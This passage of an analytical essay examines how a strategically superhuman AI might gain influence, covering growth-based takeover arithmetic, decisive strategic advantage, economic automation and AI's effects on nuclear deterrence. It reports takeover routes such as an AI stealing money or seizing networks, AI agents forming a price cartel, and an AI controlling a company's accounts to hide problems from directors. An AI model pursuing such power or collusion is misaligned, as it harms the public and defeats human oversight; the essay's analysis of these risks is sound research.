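Once an AI has the skill, the slowest way to gain influence is simply to grow faster than everyone else. Suppose an actor starts with 0.1 per cent of the world's resources. Its resources grow at a continuous rate *g*, and everyone else's grow at a continuous rate *h*. The ratio between the two starts at 1 to 999 and is multiplied by *e*^((*g* − *h*)*t*) after *t* years. The actor has half of everything when the ratio reaches 1:

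*t* = ln(999) / (*g* − *h*) ≈ 6.9 / (*g* − *h*)

| Share of the world's resources | Years if it grows 10 points faster | 30 points faster | 100 points faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 23 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 10 per cent | 47 | 16 | 4.7 |
| 50 per cent | 69 | 23 | 6.9 |
| 90 per cent | 91 | 30 | 9.1 |

A difference of 100 percentage points in continuous rates makes the ratio grow 2.7-fold each year. In every column, growing from 0.1 to 1 per cent takes the actor a third of the total time it needs to reach half, and few people would see it as a threat to the world during that period. Once it reaches 1 per cent, its rivals have about 15 years to respond before it owns half if its advantage is 30 points, and less than five years if its advantage is 100 points.

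A poorer actor needs more time, but not enormously more. If the world's wealth is about $500 trillion, Gooen's superhuman strategist, with $10 billion, starts with 1/50,000 of it. The strategist would need 36 years to reach half of the world's wealth at a 30-point advantage and 11 years at a 100-point advantage.

Growth as fast as that in the last column does happen for a while. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and had been growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. An actor with 0.1 per cent of the world that kept growing 8-fold a year would own half of it in about three and a half years. Any ordinary company would run out of customers, electricity and staff long before then. Revenue is also a poor measure of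 how much a company owns, especially when the company spends more than it earns.

### What the growth calculation leaves out

The advantage is constant in the model, but rivals imitate success. Suppose they copy enough of the actor's methods to halve its advantage every five years. An actor that starts with a 30-point advantage then never holds more than about 0.9 per cent of the world's resources, while one that starts with 100 points ends up with about 58 per cent. When imitation is this quick, only a very large initial advantage leads to dominance.

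Resistance would also slow the actor down. Governments break up monopolies, tax large fortunes and freeze enemies' accounts, and they would have more reason to do so as the actor grew. A new law might quickly eliminate a 30-point advantage.

An AI could gain influence much faster by seizing it than by growing. Cortés took control of an empire in about two years with an expedition of 500 men, which no plausible growth rate could have achieved. An AI that stole money, took over a network or helped a faction win power could gain in a week what would otherwise take decades. It could also use resources it didn't own, as a trusted adviser does. It might need much less than half of all resources, since control of one army or the payment system might be enough. The table is therefore a guide to peaceful growth without much resistance. The real time could be far shorter, or the AI might never gain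 that much influence.

### Can slow progress still produce a decisive lead?

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one actor could gain a decisive lead even in a gradual transition. Many people find such a transition reassuring because they expect rivals to stay close behind the leader. But under a standard definition from Paul Christiano, a "slow takeoff" means only that the world economy completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one, which the paper notes would still be extremely fast by historical standards. The value of a lead depends on how much progress happens during it, so a lead of a few months could become as important as a lead of decades used to be.

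Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that the best openly available models were four months behind the best closed ones. If progress were ten times faster, a four-month gap would contain more than three years of progress at today's pace. A company using the leading model would then compete with rivals whose open models were roughly as outdated as the chatbots of 2023 would be in late 2026.

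But the followers might speed up too. If they moved ten times as fast, they would cover the same distance in 12 days instead of four months. Kokotajlo's argument works best if the leader keeps its strongest models for its own research, so that no one else gets the full acceleration. A leader can also read everyone else's published discoveries while hiding its own. Ord agrees that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. Amadori and colleagues describe a stronger view, on which the gap is bound to grow once AI does the research. That view goes too far, because the leader would run into diminishing returns first and the followers could steal or rediscover its discoveries.

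The leader would also have to turn better software into something rivals could not ignore. If that took five years, the followers would have that long to catch up. Kokotajlo's argument therefore holds only if the second interval, from skill to influence, is also short.

### Why adoption might be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that interval to be long. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use the products, and reorganising institutions around them. AI may speed up the first two, but the last two depend on how fast people and organisations change. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work to use many small motors instead of one large steam engine. In risky fields such as medicine, rules and caution slow adoption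 further. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar objection from other sceptics, that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production.

Narayanan and Kapoor supported their case with a 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Use has grown considerably since. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. An organisation can evidently change how it works within months if its work is digital and its staff know the technology well.

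Most organisations are less prepared to adopt AI than an AI company is, and recent revenue figures give mixed evidence of how quickly they are adopting it. Todd's 8-fold growth rate suggests rapid adoption. But The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, as Fortune noted in December. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Anthropic has grown faster over the longer run, so some of the difference may come from customers switching suppliers.

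None of these figures measures how much authority people have given to AI. A company can buy millions of dollars' worth of AI-written code without letting an AI choose a supplier. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument seems stronger for strategy than for programming, because long-term plans are much harder to test than code.

An AI could avoid slow institutions by founding its own companies, which would have no old habits to change. These companies would still need customers, and the businesses in Andon Labs' public contest had found very few by early December. A better strategist would presumably have found more, but it could not have made strangers trust a new company right away.

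### Forecasts from 2026

Forecasters disagree by more than a decade, partly because they are forecasting different events. In August 2025, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* said that, if trends held, AI might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolated that such projects would be automated in mid-2028. According to Mowshowitz, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's own figures after METR's assessment and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

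Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind on 13 November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid recent progress in mathematics.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the question on Patel's podcast on 27 November, expects a longer wait. He gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. In July, Ord told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that self-improvement would probably not set off an explosion and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, but that was four months before METR's assessment.

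At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. Ordinary growth could hardly produce one that soon. Even with a 100-point advantage in growth rate, an actor that started with 0.1 per cent of the world's resources would have only 2 per cent after three years. AI would have to seize power, or turn against people who had already given it control of a great deal. This would also require an AI that pursues power. Christiano is concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people.

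Patel and Erdil disagree most clearly about how far progress on easily checked digital work will carry over to everything else. An AI can get thousands of reliable results a day in mathematics and programming, and Patel expects the gains there to spread to AI research and then to every field within about four years. If strategic skill has to come from real negotiations, real employees and plans that take years to fail, a date closer to Erdil's is more likely, even if AI research is almost fully automated by the end of 2027.

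## What could happen to the economic order?

AI could change the economy in two ways. It could do work that people do now, such as designing batteries or packing boxes, while people still decide what to make, buy and invest in. Or it could make those decisions as well. In the first case, the founder of a battery company could make more batteries with fewer staff. In the second, an AI directing the company might conclude that grid batteries have no future, sell the factory and put the money into cooling equipment for data centres.

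### What directing the work adds

Human decisions limit how much fast machines can produce. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had to work with in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, partly because somebody still has to decide what to compute. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues similarly that even if AI did 99 per cent of the work, the human oversight that made up the other 1 per cent would limit growth. A company that trusted its AI enough to skip this oversight could then outgrow a more careful rival.

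Whoever makes the decisions also influences what the economy produces. Consumers have a rough veto today, because a company that makes things nobody wants goes bankrupt. An AI chief executive selling to households would face the same test. But companies also sell to one another and invest for the distant future. If AIs controlled most of that spending, they could build power stations and chip factories to supply one another for years, with little benefit to households.

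AI could direct physical work long before it could do the work itself. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, imagine workers wearing cameras and microphones while an AI advises each of them and coordinates whole factories. They guess this could increase physical output about tenfold. Workers would become twice as productive and organisations three times as productive, and twice as many people would do manual work because AI had taken over office jobs.

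The threefold gain is roughly the difference between top firms and average ones. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because some of the best firms' lead comes from good locations, loyal customers or high prices, which better planning can't give to everyone. Davidson and Hadshar allow for differences in equipment but not for these other advantages. Even half of their total would be a very large gain from management alone.

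### Why growth could explode

Economies can build more machines fairly quickly, but the number of workers grows only as fast as the population. If machines could replace workers completely, an economy could turn its output into more "workers" and use those to produce still more. In the simplest version, output is proportional to the stock of machines, and the growth rate is:

*g* = *i*/*k* − *d*

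Here *i* is the share of output that people invest, *k* is the value of the machines needed to produce one unit of output a year, and *d* is the share of machines that wear out each year. With *i* = 20 per cent, *k* = 2.5 and *d* = 5 per cent, growth is only 3 per cent a year. Replacing every worker therefore isn't enough to cause explosive growth; the machines must also get better or cheaper. If *k* fell to 0.5, growth would be 35 per cent a year, and if AI researchers kept reducing *k*, growth would keep accelerating.

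Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in 2023 that AI could cause explosive growth by automating the production of both goods and ideas. But Erdil doesn't expect full automation soon; his median date for it is 2040.

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth vary enormously. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several scenarios. In one, based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, AI adds about 0.12 percentage points to annual growth. In another, based on an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, the economy grows by 30 per cent a year or more by the end of the decade.

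### Why bottleneck tasks could hold growth back

A bottleneck task is one that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the output of the whole process. Suppose a product requires many tasks in fixed proportions. If AI takes over tasks that make up a share *s* of the cost, and makes them *c* times cheaper, then the same resources can produce more by a factor of:

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*c*)

If half the tasks become nearly free and the other half cost as much as before, output only about doubles. It rises because the workers who did the cheap half can move to the expensive half, and it wouldn't rise at all if they stopped working instead. Output can grow tenfold when AI takes over 90 per cent of the tasks and a hundredfold at 99 per cent, so most of the gain comes from the last few tasks.

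Real economies are a little more flexible, since people can often use more of one thing and less of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, measure this flexibility with a number σ, which is 0 when proportions are fixed. At 1 or above, no task is essential, and making a single one free would send output to infinity. They set σ at 0.3 and calculate how much output rises if some tasks become free and nothing else changes:

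(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, so if σ is no higher than 0.5, even making all software free would raise output by at most 2 per cent. Cognitive work that people could do remotely might account for a third of GDP, and making all of it free would raise output by only 18 per cent.

The 18 per cent estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. With σ at 0.75 instead of 0.3, output would more than triple. The calculation also assumes that displaced office workers stay idle. If they could all move into the remaining work and be as productive there as the people and machines already doing it, the gain would be nearly 80 per cent. But retraining an accountant as an electrician is hard, so the true figure is probably between 18 and 80 per cent.

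Jones and Tonetti then simulate the next few decades, with automation producing new ideas and ideas producing more automation. If machines improve at the rate they have across American business, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to just 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth is close to 10 per cent by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. (As with infinite software quality, nobody should take this literally.)

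The historical case relies on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each period. Its answers imply that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. When Jones and Tonetti halve ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate, this minimum falls to 0.1 points. The simulations are better for showing how bottlenecks work than for predicting dates.

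Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement about growth to these bottlenecks. But part of it is about when automation will happen. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on a personal blog, Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because they expect automation to happen sooner than Jones considers. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

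Strategic skill could remove one of the bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that seem likely to need people for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and negotiating a delicate business deal. A strategically superhuman AI could negotiate the deal, but work such as rewiring would still need people.

Bottlenecks also make an economy easier to damage. Jones warns that one failure can stop everything that depends on it, so an AI superhuman only at software could do great harm by helping someone hack the financial system. AI could therefore become very disruptive before it made most people richer.

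### Factories and robots

Robots could remove many of the physical bottlenecks, but people would have to build the robots first. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it finishes training, whereas Davidson and Hadshar expect even a perfect humanoid robot to take years to reach production in the millions. They therefore think an industrial explosion, in which robot factories build more and better robot factories, would start after an intelligence explosion and be slower.

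They estimate the initial speed in two ways. Each year, American factories produce goods worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment, so they would need about two years to reproduce themselves. Working day and night under better management might cut this to one year. The second estimate is based on how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year, so a robot that worked three shifts at twice the usual productivity would do $240,000 worth of work. If it cost $100,000, it would earn that back in five months. Including the cost of new factories raises this estimate to about a year as well.

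Davidson and Hadshar call the paper a rough research note. Its main text puts the first doubling of the robot population at about a year, but its appendix puts it at "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a Forethought podcast episode from July 2026, the physicist Damon Binder used data on what industries buy from one another and also concluded that an economy with free labour could double roughly every year. The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder had shown such growth to be possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

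Doublings would get faster as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate itself to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If we take a middle value of three and assume the first doubling takes a year, nine doublings, a 512-fold increase, would take a little over five years. But fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when they wrote, so this would produce only about 50 million, equal to 1 per cent of the world's working-age population. Even if each robot did the work of six people, this would be far from enough to replace human labour. Car makers could speed up early growth by converting existing plants, as factories have done in wartime.

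Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate how fast a robot population could eventually grow. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they suggest a doubling time of days or weeks for robots. The comparison is weak because flies find their food ready-made, whereas a robot economy would have to run its own mines, refineries and power stations. Davidson and Hadshar expect energy, not raw materials, to be the final limit. They also acknowledge that a single kind of machine or infrastructure that was slow to get cheaper could hold back everything else. For instance, new factories usually take one or two years to build, though very determined companies have done so in less than one.

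### Who would get the income?

Workers currently receive roughly 60 to 65 per cent of American income, and the owners of capital (such as machines, buildings and software) get the rest. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the long-run split depends on the last few per cent of tasks.

| Tasks that always need people | Capital's share of income | Growth in income per person |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 per cent | Falls to zero | Eventually slows to about 0.5 per cent a year |
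| A share that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Stays at about 36 per cent | Accelerates, slowly or explosively |
| None | Rises to 100 per cent | Explodes |

In the top row, some tasks still require human workers. If machines can do 97 per cent of tasks almost for free, those tasks have almost no price, and people spend nearly all their money on the few things that still need human labour. A night nurse could then be very well paid, unless millions of displaced workers, such as accountants, also became nurses. In the bottom row, people have to compete with machines at every task. When machines improve at the historical rate, growth is nearly identical in all three cases for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from decades of good wages which of the three we were in.

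Wages could also rise before falling. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* summarises a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI automates all work over 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

Workers' share of income can shrink without making them poorer. If an economy triples in size while their share falls from 60 to 20 per cent, they earn exactly as much as before. But they go from earning one and a half times as much as the owners of capital to earning a quarter as much. This would weaken their influence as customers and donors, and their bargaining power as voters.

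The companies that develop AI may not keep capital's share of income. If several of them sell equally good models, competition will lower prices, and the profits will go to whoever owns the scarce inputs AI needs, such as chips, electricity, land or lithium. A developer would keep far more if it had a long lead, or used its best model to run its own businesses instead of selling access. A strategically superhuman AI would presumably foresee the next shortage and invest early in whatever will be scarce, which is one way a lead in planning could become lasting ownership.

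Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), ask whether the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past but right about the future. Piketty argued that inequality keeps growing unless governments stop it. Most economists disagreed with his account of history, partly because capital has usually needed workers. As owners add machines, each new one earns less and the workers who can operate them become more valuable, so wages rise. If machines could operate other machines, this check on inequality would disappear, and people who already owned a lot could reinvest their returns and pull further ahead.

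Critics of this argument can point to the top row of the table, where human bottlenecks survive and workers end up with nearly everything. People may still want human teachers, athletes and carers even if machines are better. Fortunes also shrink when owners spend them, give them away or split them among heirs. That objection is somewhat weaker if AI manages the money, because a family trust run by an excellent strategist may never make the foolish investments that have ruined rich families in the past. Neither side has shown how widely people will own capital. If pension funds and governments own most of it, a high capital share need not make a few families very rich.

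### Laws that assume human managers

Rules that act through prices should also work fairly well on AI managers. If a government taxes pollution, an AI that minimises costs will pollute less, perhaps more reliably than a human with other concerns. Incentives for hiring people should work the same way. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US, a nonprofit that wants to help workers adapt to AI, is exploring changes to corporate taxes that would keep people in work. Such incentives will be expensive if an AI can do the job for a hundredth of the wage.

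Rules that depend on where and how managers make decisions are more vulnerable. Britain taxes a foreign company as a resident if its central management and control is in Britain, which usually depends on where its directors actually make decisions. If an AI makes those decisions on rented servers in four countries, there may be no sensible way to say where the company is controlled.

Competition law has a similar gap. American prosecutors generally need evidence of an agreement to prove that rivals fixed prices. The AI agents that formed a cartel in a simulated vending market left such evidence because they agreed on prices by email. But rival shops that all use copies of one model might settle on the same high price without communicating. American law also bars one person from serving on the boards of two large competitors, but a single model can advise both boards. Regulators who look only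 at who owns each company would conclude that the companies were competing normally.

Corporate governance relies heavily on what managers want and fear. Shareholders give executives stock so that executives gain when the company does, and directors know that a court can hold them liable for disloyalty. An AI may not care about money or punishment. It is easier to control in one respect, because a board can replace it without paying severance or fighting it in court. But the board has to know that something is wrong, and if the AI also prepares the accounts and briefs the directors, they may have no independent way to find out. Requiring a second supplier's AI to audit the first would help somewhat, as long as the two did not have the same faults.

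### Jobs and revenue in 2026

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if employment had followed its trend from 2005 to 2019. The figure comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November study by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that companies were mostly hiring fewer people rather than laying them off, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026).

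According to the study, AI may explain only part of the gap. Companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates then rose, both of which would have slowed hiring even without AI. The study's evidence from job advertisements is more specific. In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of advertisements that were for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

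Payroll records also suggest that AI is affecting young workers most. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected whole companies. Experienced workers kept their jobs, and pay changed much less than employment.

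Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found almost the opposite. Real wage growth in occupations that use AI heavily fell by 6.7 per cent after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Both studies may be right about jobs. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, compared whole occupations, which could easily hide a fall in employment among the youngest workers. Their wage result is less convincing as evidence about AI. The effect was largest for service workers and absent for top earners, and pay at the bottom had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, so some of the slowdown may be a return to normal.

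US finance and information companies have cut jobs faster this year, losing an average of 28,000 a month, according to The Straits Times' *Tech, finance sectors in US losing 28,000 jobs monthly show AI impact* (2026). Technology companies and banks often cite AI as a reason for layoffs, probably partly because it sounds better to investors than weak sales.

None of this shows that AI is directing the economy. The missing jobs are mainly entry-level ones, in which people carry out others' decisions, and human managers chose not to fill them. AI companies' revenue doesn't measure AI's authority either, and OpenAI's annualised $50 billion is equivalent to less than 0.2 per cent of American GDP. Revenue is also an unreliable measure of how much work AI does, since a price cut may lower revenue while use rises.

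The decline in entry-level hiring could still affect who directs companies later. Irwin and Brown report the study's warning that young people may miss the experience they need to advance. The battery founder learned whom to trust by making small decisions before she made large ones. If companies stop training junior staff now, by the 2040s they may have few people who could check an AI's strategy or take over from the AI.

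## What could happen to the balance of power between states?

A country whose economy grew by 30 per cent a year while its rivals' grew by 3 per cent could soon outspend all of them on weapons. Before 1945, it could probably have conquered them. Nuclear weapons made conquest far too dangerous, and much of the debate about AI and international politics is about whether AI could make it possible again.

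In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million top programmers. He drew on a paper written with his colleague Joel Predd. They think AGI could suddenly produce "wonder weapons" that give a decisive edge to whoever has them first, or shift the balance of power more broadly. It could also help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, create artificial agents that themselves threaten security, and make relations between states less stable.

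James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, considers wonder weapons and a broad shift in power too unlikely to justify an arms race or a preventive attack. He is more worried about terrorists with AI-designed diseases. He argues in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even a superintelligence would struggle to undo the effects of nuclear weapons.

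### What nuclear weapons prevent

North Korea has 7 per cent as many people as the United States, a tiny economy and thousands fewer nuclear warheads. Yet it is fairly safe from invasion, because it could destroy some of the invader's cities. Fearon compares conflicts without nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

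A strategically superhuman AI could help a government in such an auction by judging how far its rival would go and by bluffing, which models already did skilfully in Payne's simulated crises. But it could not easily change which side cared more about the outcome.

All this depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed three ways a rival could remove it: destroying every weapon at once, disabling the systems that carry launch orders, or building missile defences good enough to stop any surviving missiles.

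### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Nuclear weapons are hardest to find on submarines, which can patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that move often and hide in tunnels or under bridges and netting.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) explains how a country with a large AI lead might find a rival's nuclear-armed submarines and missile trucks by the mid-2030s. In some conditions, a moving submarine leaves a wake on the surface that radar satellites can detect. If the sky is clear, other satellites could use laser pulses to find even a stationary submarine up to 200 metres down. Underwater drones would then follow it. The radar satellites could also track the trucks.

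Winter-Levy expects the defender to respond at every step. It could jam the sensors, sabotage those near its coast, or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the researcher Edward Geist thinks AI may act as a "fog of war machine" that improves deception more than detection. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies can't follow. This might work in the first two, but Lake Qinghai is only about 30 metres deep, so Pimpale's lasers could search it easily.

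An attacker would need to be nearly certain of destroying each target. If it had an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it would destroy all ten only 60 per cent of the time, and a single survivor might carry 200 warheads. At 99 per cent per submarine, it would succeed 90 per cent of the time. If it also had to destroy 100 trucks, with a 99 per cent chance for each, its chance of destroying everything would fall to 33 per cent.

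The chances might not be independent, since one better sensor could expose all the submarines at once. The overall odds would then be much higher, but the attacker could not test the whole plan beforehand. Lalwani doubts that a president would believe without question an AI that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean. This did not give the United States a decisive advantage, partly because the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons besides those on its submarines. Temporary advantages like this may well arise again.

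### Shooting down the survivors

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike. Pimpale gives an example in which a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a rival can add missiles more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the cost advantage. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of cheap interceptors stationed in orbit.

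At any moment, however, most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth. If only one in a hundred could reach a missile in time, countering each additional missile launched at the same moment from the same area would require another $10 million worth of interceptors, and the rival would regain its advantage. The defence would also have to be extremely reliable. If it had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of 200 warheads, two would get through on average. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, it would need about a 99.95 per cent chance of stopping each one.

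A rival can also evade the defence. Fearon mentions hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo, and small bombs smuggled into the attacker's cities in advance. He doubts that governments could keep out every bomb when they can't keep out drugs. This is a good argument that deterrence would survive, but a world in which states hide nuclear weapons in one another's cities would be much more dangerous than today's, and Fearon acknowledges that countermeasures can bring new risks.

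### Attacking the command systems

A state may have hundreds of hidden missiles and still be unable to retaliate if the order to launch never reaches them. AI's skill at hacking makes it more plausible that an attacker could block that order. Fearon proposes isolating nuclear systems more rigorously from outside networks and protecting the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. A cyberattack would also disrupt communications only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the links were restored.

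Encryption has looked less reliable since 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI used AI to discover weaknesses in existing cryptography. The printed tables are safer, because no amount of intelligence can break the code if both sides use a random table only once and nobody copies it. An attacker could still jam the signal or bribe the person who guards the table.

Pimpale also thinks hackers are unlikely to take over early-warning systems but might confuse or delay them. Many nuclear states plan to launch when their sensors detect an attack, before any bomb lands. Submarine-launched missiles on low, fast paths could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, so even a short delay would matter. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash generals and heads of state, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the worst problems.

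### Could all these protections fail together?

A country that loses one protection against an ordinary rival can still rely on the others. Pimpale argues that a rival with a large lead in AI could weaken most of them at once, because they all depend on military engineering being expensive. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, the rival could build satellites, drones and interceptors cheaply, while the other country still paid the old price for each new submarine.

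His figures support a smaller saving than the tenfold one he suggests. At two rocket companies he examined, research and administration made up about half to 70 per cent of spending. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall only two- to threefold. A tenfold reduction would require similar savings throughout the supply chain, which may be possible for some components. For example, a device that satellites use to work out which way they are facing can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

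The main disagreement is about speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument is strongest if defenders have years to respond, and Lalwani said that a sudden leap in AI "could really change the calculus". But the attacker needs time too. Rivals would see thousands of satellites going up and could respond before the network was complete. Hacking and better analysis of existing sensor data are more worrying because a country could improve both in secret and within months.

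A first strike would also have to work against more than one country. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike* says a state would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. If the United States disarmed China alone, Russia would still have its arsenal and would know that the United States was willing to launch a disarming strike.

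Fearon's side has the stronger argument for the next several years, provided that governments notice new threats and pay for countermeasures. Its confidence is harder to justify if one country completes a decade's worth of military research in a single year, because nobody knows which countermeasures would still work.

### Dominance without a first strike

A state could become much more powerful without being able to disarm a nuclear rival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this "subnuclear dominance" in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Their examples include better drones and a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A nuclear-armed victim could threaten to retaliate against such an attack, but the threat would not be very believable if the attack killed few people and nobody could prove who carried it out.

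Most countries have no nuclear weapons. Some have a nuclear-armed ally that promises to protect them, but the rest would have only conventional forces to use against a leader in AI. Fearon accepts that the first country to use AI well on the battlefield may be able to seize territory in places like these, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. But he guesses that AI will eventually favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground under accurate fire.

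He also points out that building a new drone swarm and teaching soldiers to use it takes thousands of decisions by people who disagree. A strategically superhuman AI would presumably be good at settling such disagreements, so it might help an army more by reorganising it than by inventing new weapons.

Strategically superhuman AI might also get results without fighting. It could help a government choose its allies, time its trade offers and exploit quarrels among its rivals, leaving an opponent isolated. The opponent's nuclear arsenal would still protect it from invasion, but wouldn't make other states trade with it.

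### Fear of falling behind

A rival of the United States might start a war to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage through AI, even if no such advantage was ever possible. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain that the rival's fear rests on three beliefs: that AI can produce such an advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would then threaten the rival's survival. If a foreign leader gives the first belief a 50 per cent chance of being true, and each of the others a 50 per cent chance if the ones before it are true, she sees a 12.5 per cent chance that all three are true. If the United States could persuade her to lower her estimate for the third belief to 20 per cent, the total would fall to 5 per cent.

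Promises may not be enough, since an aggressive government would make the same ones while waiting for its advantage. A peaceful government might also lose an election, or become less peaceful once nobody could stop it. Patell and Guest therefore consider measures that would make an attack difficult or impossible even if a later government wanted one. They admit that reassurance would be hard if the rival were certain America was about to gain overwhelming power.

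Governments have considered preventive attacks before. Hendrycks and colleagues note that in the early 1960s the United States thought seriously about crippling China's nuclear programme. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that anyone would go to war over AI. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to stop the rival's programme, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. But in the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to avoid a much smaller shift in power. Rendall and colleagues think a similar gamble would be most likely if a rival were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. METR's findings at Anthropic make this harder to dismiss than it was a year ago. Taiwan adds to the danger, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips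 and China claims it as its territory.

Fear can also lead states to automate their nuclear forces. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to help it retaliate if its leaders were killed, and a state that expects to lose its missiles in minutes has a similar reason to remove people from the launch process. Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confident nuclear states are in their second-strike capability, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed. Advances that protect one state's submarines and mobile launchers may therefore make all states safer, including its rivals.

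### Could mutual sabotage keep the peace?

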